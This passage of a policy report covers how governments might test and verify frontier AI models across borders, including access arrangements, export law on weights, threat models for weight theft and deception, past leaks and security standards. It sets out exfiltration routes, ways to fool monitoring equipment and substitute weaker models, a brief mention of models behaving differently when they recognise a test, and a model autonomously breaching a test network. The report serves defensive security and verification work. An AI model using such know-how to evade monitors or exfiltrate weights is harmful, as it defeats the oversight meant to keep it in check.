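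CAISI has become harder for outsiders to follow. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* relayed a Reuters report that the department had taken down its page on the May agreements. In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) published his letter about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings. Some findings still appeared in July. In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the commerce secretary to explain reports that assessments had been blocked and why CAISI had lost two leaders since April, one after four days in the job.

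### The EU's power to demand access

The EU's AI Act gives regulators the power to compel access to models. Article 92 lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate large-scale risks. The Commission can demand access through an interface "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. The article does not explicitly mention weights, though "technical means" might include them. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026.

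Article 78 requires officials to request only the data they strictly need, protect it, and delete it once they no longer need it. It also lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, where necessary, under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. It does not limit this sharing to allies. Still, a legal power is weaker evidence of access than a history of completed tests, and a foreign developer might leave the European market rather than hand over something it considered too sensitive.

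### Joint tests

According to UK AISI, Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 that their institutes would test models jointly and share research, staff and access to models. Britain's May 2026 agreement with Australia's institute is narrower. UK AISI describes it as covering evaluation practice and research findings.

In one recent joint test, UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Moonshot AI released it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, so the testers evidently used a hosted version. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

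The hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run. They based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability on a single set of 41 tasks, so its margin of error was wider than for the other models. They tested the closed American models with system safeguards switched off, which normally requires the developer's cooperation. If Moonshot kept to its schedule, anyone could download the weights four days later and run the missing tests on their own machines without outside monitoring.

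A wider group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, met in Seoul in July to continue work on best practice, according to UK AISI. Its first joint exercise, in 2024, used Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta had already published. Open models are convenient for such exercises because nobody has to protect them, but this also means the exercises do little to test whether institutes can share a secret model safely. China was not among the network's founding members.

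| Tester | Access to the model | Who can keep logs | What it can pass to other governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | By consent, apparently through an interface | AISI and the developer | Research findings, and model access under the 2024 agreement with the US |
| CAISI | By consent, sometimes in classified environments | Terms not public | Joint findings with AISI, but no published general terms |
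| EU AI Office | By law, through an interface or other technical means | The office, until it no longer needs the data, and the developer | Confidential information, under a suitable agreement |
| UK AISI and CAISI, testing Kimi K3 | A hosted version, already released | The testers and the host | The institutes published their results |

No government is confirmed to have received a copy of a foreign company's secret weights under any of these arrangements, though CAISI's classified work could involve a copy of some model's weights. On-site testing is not confirmed either, although Anthropic's offer of staff brings testers closer to the developer.

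### Records that developers must keep

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the office confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

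New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The EU has a voluntary code of practice that developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each of their riskiest models, and keep the supporting documents for ten years after release. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of weights, and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

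Most of this falls well short of an audit trail. A framework describes what a developer intends to do, and an incident report describes something that went wrong, so a verifier could not use either to add up a data centre's chip-hours or repeat a stretch of training. The AI Act comes closer because it requires developers to document the computing power and time they spent on training and give this to the AI Office on request. But this is a total for one model rather than a log of everything the chips did.

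A foreign government can read whatever developers publish, but confidential records are harder to obtain. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests and lets officials pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, a list that does not include foreign regulators. The main duties in New York and Illinois do not provide for sending records abroad either. The US Constitution forbids states from making treaties and requires Congress's consent for their agreements with foreign powers, so any regular exchange would have to go through the federal government. Of these laws, only the AI Act expressly provides for sharing records with foreign regulators.

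### What redaction hides

SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

A developer can have good reasons for such cuts, since a detailed account of how its security failed could help an attacker. But someone with only the public version cannot tell a justified cut from a self-serving one, or know whether the missing passages would weaken the developer's claims.

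A foreign government that received redacted audit records would be in the same position. It could ask for a reviewer it trusts to read the full version, or at least for a hash of that version on the day the developer completes it. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted text but does not require them to deposit a hash, so a regulator who asks for the text three years later may have trouble proving that nobody has edited it.

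### Sending weights abroad under US export law

A developer willing to send its weights to a foreign verifier would also need to consider export controls. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, added a worldwide licence requirement for exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bureau would refuse applications by default, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). An exception could apply to some close allies, but a Chinese verifier would have had almost no chance of receiving a copy legally.

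The government never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before some of its requirements were due to start, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule and told officials not to apply it, as Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reported. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the rule, with effect from 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the repeal also removed 4E091, the entry for model weights on the export-control list.

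Although the entry is gone, the Commerce Department can still send an individual company a letter requiring a licence to export weights. On 12 June 2026, it required Anthropic to get a licence for any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including to its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's tests later showed that weaker models could find the same software flaws. A second letter lifted the requirement on 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

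The legal basis was weak. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that giving someone access to the weights probably is a release, but that letting them query the model through an interface probably is not, because they never see the weights or the code. The Commerce Department could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy many of a model's abilities by training its own model on the answers. The essay argues that this reply is unconvincing, since the deemed-export rule excludes compiled software even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it with great effort.

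Export rules affect inspections as well as copies of the weights. If a Chinese inspector in a Virginia data centre could read the weights, the visit might count as an export to China even though the file never left the building. Showing the inspector only a hash and some test scores would carry much less legal risk. The November 2026 rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to a US-based company. A jointly run test centre at a neutral site in Singapore would therefore probably need US permission for its hardware. Any inspection agreement would have to settle these permissions in advance, because a single letter could otherwise halt it.

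### Partners and rivals

Testing between partners clearly works, at least while all the partners want it to. The institutes have tested dozens of models, many before release, and developers have kept selling them. But a government cannot judge from this record how safe a copy of the weights would be if another country held it, because the institutes seem to have done most of their work without a copy.

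In the published tests, developers cooperated by switching off safeguards and lending staff. A developer in a rival country might substitute a weaker model, and a tester working through an interface would have little chance of noticing. Secure hardware might help prove which model is running, but the published accounts of these tests do not describe using it for that purpose.

Dong (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that access to advanced models depends more on geopolitical camps than on safety records, and that Beijing cannot separate tests built around closed American models from the interests of the companies that make those models. Washington gets little reassurance from Chinese safety pledges that outsiders cannot verify. A few weeks later, Anthropic left AISI out, which showed that belonging to the right camp does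 not guarantee access either.

Dong wants scientists from both countries to develop independent checks that do not expose weights. Dong expects these checks will have to run continuously, because models change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test. IFP, an American think tank, similarly wants Washington to use its official dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. It also recommends that US agencies agree on security guidelines for protecting model weights and test them in a government facility. If the United States still needs to do this for its own companies' weights, it is not ready to protect a rival's weights.

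## How weights could be stolen: expert assessments and recorded cases

A developer's security team mostly worries about outsiders breaking in. A government that sends weights abroad must also worry about the people who receive them, and the recipient must ask whether it got the real model. The threat model, a list of what could go wrong and who might cause it, therefore has to cover both theft and deception.

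### What there is to steal or falsify

A thief may find a decryption key nearly as useful as the weights themselves. A typical key is 32 bytes long, and anyone who has it and an encrypted copy of the weights can run the model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* reports that many specialists think a chip's power use, sound and radio emissions leak information too slowly to reveal a whole model. These leaks could still reveal a key, because it is so small. A thief who steals a signing key can also forge audit records that look genuine.

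A foreign intelligence service might want the training methods in audit records, and it might also want the customer conversations in server logs for reasons unrelated to AI. The verifier has to keep its test questions secret from the prover.

Theft usually hurts the prover, but the verifier is usually the victim of deception, since the prover has the most reason to hand over a weaker model, forge a log or deliberately lose an awkward record. Outsiders are also a threat to both parties. A criminal group might steal weights to sell, and a third country could tamper with the records just to make the two parties accuse each other.

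### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND (2024) sorts attackers into five groups by "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5, and pairs each group with the security level that should stop it. Much of the later work on weight theft uses these terms.

| Attackers | People and time | Budget for one operation | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
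| OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

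RAND groups disgruntled employees with crime syndicates because defending against either costs about the same. An employee has far less money and skill but starts inside the organization. The most capable countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5.

RAND says systems at each of its first four security levels can "likely" stop the attackers that level is meant for, but it describes a system at the top level, SL5, only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most attackers at that level. In 2024 RAND thought nobody could yet build an SL5 system. The levels cover the theft, copying or imitation of weights but not tampering, so a system could meet SL5 and still hold altered or substituted weights.

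To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, six government security specialists and two experts on insider threats. The researchers listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, and found real cases of the vast majority. The list has nine categories: running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, breaking the access controls, going around them, attacking the AI software, reaching protected data or networks, entering the building, corrupting suppliers, and recruiting or coercing staff.

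The experts estimated how likely each type of attacker was to succeed with each method, and revised their estimates over several rounds and in workshops. Some of the results follow.

| Method | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Finding an extra, less secure copy | 40–60% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Compromising services or equipment from suppliers | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
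| Bribing or persuading staff | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Getting an agent hired | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Defeating tamper-resistant hardware | up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Armed break-in | up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% |

Each figure is the experts' estimate of the chance that a single attempt achieves a real step towards the weights. They assumed an average technology company with SL1 defences, plus whatever specific defence the method has to overcome. A thief normally needs several such steps, so the figures are not the odds of stealing a model. However, a state can try more than once.

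RAND counts eight methods in its text that are probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for states, though its scores seem to put nine in that group. Either way, a company that has only fought off criminals may have no defence against any of them.

The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about spies, suppliers, break-ins and what states can do, which matter most for an agreement between rivals. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most.

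RAND gives good reasons to think the estimates are too low. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. States also reuse their tools, so the next operation costs much less than the first. But the estimates could also be too high, and nobody has checked the percentages against a count of real attempts, so they are more useful for comparing methods than for calculating risk.

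### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Stealing the methods behind a model may let a thief improve every model they train afterwards, whereas stealing its weights gives them only that model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to these methods. It cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

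They found 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Six were new, including recruiting former employees, coaxing details out of someone in conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The 20 experts they consulted consistently rated human sources as the biggest concern. An engineer can reveal an important idea just by talking about it, but can't pass on a trillion weights that way.

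A thief needs chips, data and good engineers to make much direct use of a stolen method, so a criminal gang would probably have to sell it. A rival great power already has engineers and data, and a method that saves computing power is especially valuable to a country short of chips.

On-site inspection can also leak training methods. An inspector who reads detailed training logs could remember enough to do real damage without breaking any rule, and searching the inspector for hidden drives wouldn't prevent this. Keeping the weights at home therefore protects the weights better than it protects the methods. Sending the weights abroad doesn't avoid the problem, because weights can themselves reveal some of the methods used to make them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note.

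### How well developers protect their own copies

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay published by IFP, Nevo argues that the United States would need years to protect its AI systems from hostile states, even if national security depended on it tomorrow. Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier models and defend them against the most capable states' top operations.

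Nevo's evidence about the companies comes from their published commitments. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, which would leave those models open to theft by crime syndicates and insiders. OpenAI's equivalent policy named no specific security measures even for models that made chemical or biological terrorism significantly more likely. Companies may do more than they promise, and the essay relies on sources from 2025 and earlier.

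In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts what the field most needed. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first, hardware that protects weights while they are in use ranked fourth, and a tamper-proof module for storing them ranked eighth. Gekker and colleagues conclude that state threats exceed what any one company can handle.

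These four assessments are not fully independent, because Sella Nevo is an author of both RAND studies, the IFP essay and the survey. Three of the survey's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells AI security services and could profit from some of the recommendations, as the paper discloses. The shared conclusion may well be right, but the agreement is weaker evidence for it than four independent assessments would be.

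### A checkpoint's journey abroad

When a developer sends a checkpoint to a foreign laboratory for testing, each stage of the transfer offers different chances to steal the file or deceive the other side.

| Stage | How someone could steal the weights | How someone could deceive the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Find a leftover working copy or a fault in the export software | Prepare a weaker model |
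| Transit | Intercept the file and its key, or take the drive | Swap the file |
| Storage | Recruit staff, compromise suppliers, copy backups | Alter the file or the access log |
| Use | Copy the weights from memory, or leak them through results | Report results from another model, or hide extra tests |
| Deletion | Keep an undeclared copy, or recover a badly wiped one | Certify a deletion that never happened |

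Exporting the checkpoint means making a copy outside the developer's normal routine. Temporary copies are easy to forget, and RAND lists leftover checkpoints among the files that security teams may not know exist. Permissions can also be too broad. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 TB of private data because an access token covered more files than its staff intended. At 2 bytes per weight, 38 TB could hold 19 models with one trillion weights each.

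Sending an encrypted file and its key by the same courier would be unwise. Physical drives can be lost. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB drive in the street. It contained details of security patrols, camera locations and measures to protect the Queen. Border officials can also demand to examine a device. News outlets reported that someone had probably copied the contents of US commerce secretary Carlos Gutierrez's laptop during an official visit to China in late 2007.

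The laboratory might then store the checkpoint on an air-gapped network, meaning one with no outside connection. This greatly reduces the risk of theft but does not eliminate it. RAND cites a security company's count of 17 malware families that used USB devices to cross air gaps over 15 years, all probably the work of states. One expert told RAND that automatic tests on classified networks detected about 300 unintended communications a year.

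The weights are usually unencrypted while the tests run, and each testing tool adds code that might contain a flaw. In January 2024 researchers revealed LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program read data another had left in a graphics chip's memory, which could include model weights. Test results might also leak information, at a rate that depends on how much data the laboratory is allowed to send out.

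Deletion is the hardest stage to check. The laboratory can wipe a drive in front of witnesses, but it cannot prove that no other drive holds a copy. Honest organisations also make mistakes when deleting data, and RAND found several companies that had disposed of hard drives without properly destroying the data on them.

### Every new holder is a new risk

A second holder of the weights brings its own employees, guards, cleaners, software and suppliers. Thieves got into the network of Target, an American retail chain, through its heating and air-conditioning system and took the financial details of 110 million customers. Attackers seeking US government personnel records used a credential they had stolen from a subcontractor to get data from tens of millions of security-clearance forms.

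The risk of theft depends largely on the least careful holder. If a developer's own copy has a 2 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year and a foreign laboratory's copy has a 10 per cent chance, the chance of losing at least one is about 12 per cent. Even if the developer spent heavily to cut its own risk to 1 per cent, the total would fall only to about 11 per cent. The two copies may also share a weakness, such as a common supplier. When hackers broke into Okta, a company that manages logins, they gained access to 366 of its customers.

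The recipient's government poses a different threat because it doesn't need to break in. RAND mostly assumed the thief was a foreign state working in secret, and warned that companies would find it significantly harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers entered data centres across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint. A government could also act quietly. For decades, American and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened the encryption it sold to other governments.

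A laboratory could therefore reach SL5 against every outsider and still hand the model to its own country's intelligence service, which it might not regard as theft. Security ratings for foreign facilities would reassure a sender about third parties, but they don't measure the recipient's intentions.

### When both sides are hostile

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, MIRI researcher Naci Cankaya plans for the worst case, in which the prover and verifier are both hostile states with the most advanced hacking abilities in the world, each working with all its domestic companies. The prover wants to break the agreement undetected, and the verifier wants to steal the prover's weights, code and training data under cover of checking them.

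A cheating prover would have to disable the verifier's monitoring equipment and also make it keep producing believable records, since a gap would reveal the cheating. A thieving verifier could try to hide data in the signals its equipment is allowed to send, use radio or sound to send data through the building's walls, or recruit the inspectors and guards. Cankaya suggests that the prover insist on inspection teams whose members come from different backgrounds and watch one another.

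Neither side can trust the other's chips, even after inspecting them, so Cankaya assumes that a state will rely only on processors made and assembled in its own country.

The plan doesn't require perfect security everywhere, because both sides want to avoid getting caught. Cankaya takes this idea of a "covert adversary" from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. Such an adversary won't cheat if the chance of detection (*p*) multiplied by the loss it would suffer if caught (*C*) is greater than its expected gain (*G*), or *p* × *C* > *G*.

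Random checks can make *p* high even if the verifier re-runs few jobs. Suppose the verifier re-runs a random 1 per cent of all recorded computing jobs, and each check reliably exposes a forbidden job. A prover who hides one forbidden job has a 1 per cent chance of getting caught, but one who hides 300 has about a 95 per cent chance. Large-scale covert training would take many jobs, so it should be hard to hide this way.

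Cankaya also considers what to do when a record fails to match, which might mean cheating but could also result from a software bug or a cosmic ray flipping a bit. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every fault as a violation, but the prover can pass off cheating as a malfunction if the verifier accepts every excuse. Cankaya wants the parties to test the equipment for false alarms and agree beforehand on an investigation that reveals more at each step until it finds the cause. The draft doesn't settle how to do this in a way that satisfies both parties, and Cankaya calls the draft's threat model under-developed.

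### Whether the fear of getting caught prevents theft

Deterrence works much less well against theft than against forbidden training. A prover caught training a secret model may have to stop before it gets much benefit, but a thief caught after copying the weights still has them.

Suppose an attempted theft has a chance *s* of success and a chance *d* of detection. Its expected value to the thief is *s* × *G* − *d* × *C*, where *G* is the value of the model and *C* is the loss from getting caught. If *G* is 1,000 and *C* is 50, the attempt has a positive expected value whenever *s* is above 5 per cent, even if detection is certain. These numbers are invented, but a state that considers frontier AI decisive for its security might well see the choice this way.

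The consequences of getting caught may also be minor. If the main penalty is the end of the agreement, a state that plans to leave anyway has little to lose, and a country that never joined has even less. According to RAND, most long-running intrusions by skilled groups also go undiscovered for years. Cankaya concedes that an attacker could build a replica of the monitoring equipment, practise in secret and use only the attacks that worked.

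Deterrence still has some value before the theft is complete. A thief usually has to get past several defences and then move a very large file, and someone could notice at any step. As calculated earlier, 2 TB would take more than eighteen days to leave over a 10-megabit line. An alarm on the second day would prevent most of the loss if someone then cut the line.

A recipient with a legitimate copy doesn't have to take any of these steps, and the sender can hardly check how the recipient uses the model. The covert-adversary argument depends on detection, so it is of very little use for weights that have already gone abroad. It is much more useful when the weights stay with the prover. In Cankaya's design, confidential data never leaves the monitored site, even in encrypted form.

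### Leaks and thefts so far

The best-known leak began with an attempt at controlled sharing. In February 2023 Meta announced its LLaMA model and gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted them on a public file-sharing network. By mid-March hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not get the model back. That July it released a successor that almost anyone could download.

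In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an overenthusiastic employee of a customer with early access. The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company trace a file to its recipient. Watermarks could also be useful to governments, since two holders of identical files can each blame the other for a leak. However, a watermark identifies the culprit only after the leak, and a careful thief might remove it.

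RAND describes these as one known case, and arguably two, of a leading model leaking irreversibly. Neither leak required exceptional hacking skill, and as far as anyone knows, both began with people who had permission to use the weights. This makes them unusually relevant to a plan for sharing models with foreign laboratories. No known disaster followed either leak, but both models were far weaker than today's.

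A Google engineer, Linwei Ding, stole methods and designs instead of weights. In 2022 and 2023 Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files about Google's AI chips and data-centre software to a personal account. US prosecutors brought charges in March 2024, and a jury convicted Ding in January 2026. Ding kept working at Google for months after the uploads began, so even a rich company with a large security team can take a long time to notice theft by an insider.

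States have put much more effort into reaching targets they considered important. The computers at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz had no normal connection to the internet. To sabotage the plant with the Stuxnet computer worm, the attackers reportedly set up several front companies to get one mechanic inside with a USB drive. They also attacked five suppliers first. A foreign intelligence service might make a similar effort to gain access through a maintenance worker or inspector at a site holding frontier weights.

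This record is almost certainly incomplete. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because the files appeared in public, while a state that stole weights would have strong reason to use them in secret. Companies may not notice a theft, or may prefer not to announce it. The lack of a confirmed state theft among public incidents is therefore weak evidence that none has happened. The record also doesn't show how many attempts failed, so nobody can use it to calculate a success rate.

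### AI systems that break into networks

RAND's experts made their estimates in 2024, when sophisticated hacking still took skilled people a lot of time, but that has changed quickly. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose design had gone through a security review. The models had to find their own way in because the testers had not planted one.

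*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the model broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

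The test was easier than a real theft in some ways, because a setup error gave the model a head start and no security team was trying to stop it. The model's task was to compromise a network, which is different from removing terabytes of weights unnoticed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the slightly older GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but reported no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra scored 52 per cent on evasion tasks, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51. This may be the more important result for a covert adversary, who must avoid detection.

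OpenAI, however, could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold, which covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

These results suggest that RAND's budgets are out of date. A group with $10,000 could once hire one capable person for a few weeks, and it might now run an AI system hundreds of times for the same money. The gap between criminals and intelligence services has probably narrowed for hacking, but it hasn't closed, because criminals still can't buy a state's wiretaps, legal cover or agents inside a company. A facility that could keep out an OC3 group in 2024 may not keep one out today. Defenders can use the same AI systems to find their own flaws before attackers do, though Nevo expects defenders to be slower because they have to test and approve every change.

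The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra with the model's cyber safeguards switched off, so the public should not get the same help from it. Someone who stole the weights could probably remove those safeguards and then use the model to look for a way into another developer's network.

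## Written standards for moving, storing and deleting a copy of the weights

No written standard specifically covers sending a checkpoint to a foreign laboratory. A developer's security team would have to combine general rules on encryption, keys, secure rooms and the disposal of drives. The SL5 Standard of March 2026 comes closest to a standard for the weights themselves, but it is meant for a company guarding its own models, not for two states exchanging one.

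### Why the usual standards fit badly

Many American security rules build on SP 800-53, a catalogue from NIST, the US standards agency. It contains over a thousand measures, called controls, in 20 families such as access control, audit and media protection. An organisation starts from a low, moderate or high baseline, depending on how much harm a breach could do. It can then add an overlay, which adapts the controls to one kind of system.

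The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares this catalogue and other common standards with the needs of data centres that train frontier models. Its main finding is that none of the standards was designed for such data centres. For example, they do not adequately cover checkpoint access or integrity, even though each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model. They also lack a common vocabulary for events such as weight theft. The foundation recommends treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system and writing overlays on NIST's high-impact baseline. It studied only data centres with one owner and one user, so its analysis does not cover a laboratory that holds another country's model.

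NIST has started to fill the gap. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July 2026 draft, confirms that AI data centres lack established standards. It calls for operators to keep chain-of-custody records that follow data from its arrival to its effect on a model's weights, and to log access automatically instead of relying on occasional audits. It also suggests that some high-security sites could limit the speed of data entering and leaving. The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, staff and suppliers to a separate effort. Another NIST draft, a January 2026 outline for an overlay on predictive AI, assumes systems of moderate impact, which is far too low a starting point for a frontier model in a rival's hands.

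RAND also has an SL3 standard. NIST's agenda for a July 2026 workshop lists a talk on it by RAND's Jair Aguirre, in the same session as talks on the SL5 Standard and on a CAISI framework for data-centre security. Two allies might accept SL3 for redacted audit records or an outdated model, but it is not meant to stop the intelligence services that will target a current frontier model.

### The SL5 Standard

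The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025, wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the requirements for SL5 as an overlay on SP 800-53, with 43 controls from ten of the catalogue's families. The first version, 0.1, covers measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff. Its cover is marked "Preliminary Draft", although the group's *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (2026) lists it as published, with an update on 4 June.

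The central idea is the weight enclave, a group of machines that store and run the weights. The enclave sits inside a larger network that has no outside connection. Staff may not write and run code interactively in the enclave, and every program must be tested and digitally signed before it runs there. Each enclave must fit in a single building, and enclaves may not connect directly to each other over a network.

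Hardware at the enclave's edge limits how fast data can leave, so that a thief who gets past every other defence still cannot send the weights out in a reasonable time. The draft gives no number because the right limit depends on the size of the model and the threat. At 100 kilobits per second (about 12,500 characters of plain text), a 2 TB file would take about five years to leave. As Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge, this works only if the model is much larger than the outputs the enclave has to send. It also does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

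The building rules come mostly from ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' directive on rooms for secret material. Walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier, with shielding to stop radio signals from escaping. The racks that process the weights need their own shielding that weakens signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. Two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times, and everyone else needs an escort.

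Some of these rules would hinder an inspection. The draft bans cameras and microphones from the secure area, so a verifier wanting to install monitoring cameras would need an exception. A foreign inspector would be very unlikely to receive the top clearance, and the company's most trusted staff would have to escort the inspector throughout.

A standard does not by itself make a facility secure. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the Task Force, states in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice does not reach SL5 and that, on the present course, developers will probably automate AI research before they reach it. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, or whether suitable chips will arrive in time.

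The draft is also weak on compliance. It lets a company's own chief security officer or site manager certify the building, and it lists the value of such self-certification among its open questions. A state that sent its best model abroad could hardly accept the recipient's signature as proof of security. It would want its own inspectors to examine the building and re-inspect it later.

### Couriers and cables

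The SL5 Standard allows network links between a company's secure buildings. At each connection, the data must pass through two encryptors in a row, each from a different supplier, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. The National Security Agency calls this the "Rule of Two". Both encryptors must be validated to Level 3 of the four levels in FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic devices. A typical Level 3 device erases its keys if someone opens the cover. Government users can get encryptors with a stricter NSA certification.

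Any transfer too large for the enclave's outgoing limit has to go on encrypted physical media. This normally includes the weights, so a courier would carry a 2 TB checkpoint on a drive. The rule could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether several encryptors in series can protect a long-distance link against a leading state, and they ask for evidence that might change the rule.

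The courier rule adds little delay to a single delivery to a foreign laboratory, since a drive holding 2 TB on a twelve-hour flight moves data at an average of about 370 megabits per second. A spy who taps a cable can record the encrypted file from far away without anyone noticing, whereas someone who wants to copy a drive must first get hold of it. A permanent link also gives hackers a route into the enclave. The drive could still carry malicious software, so the recipient should open it on an isolated machine.

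The draft adds no controls to SP 800-53's media-protection family, so the general rules apply to the drive. These require an organisation to protect media outside its secure areas, account for them throughout the journey and restrict the work to authorised people. The rules were not written for a courier who hands a drive to a foreign government, so the two states would have to agree on who holds it at the airport and whether customs officers may open the case.

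### A building for the copy

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a kind of data center that might hold the copy. It would run trained models but not train new ones, and RAND aims for it to meet SL5. The design divides the site into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which let data through in only one direction, for example because the sending end has a light source but no receiver. The site would therefore need one path for incoming questions and another for outgoing answers. RAND also wants mathematical proofs that the protocols between the parts behave as specified.

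The site would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a set of slides by Comer and Young (2026), one of whom works at RAND, shows a similar approach, with custom equipment, no networking, few physical inputs and almost no staff on site. Comer and Young see little to gain from adding controls to a general-purpose data centre.

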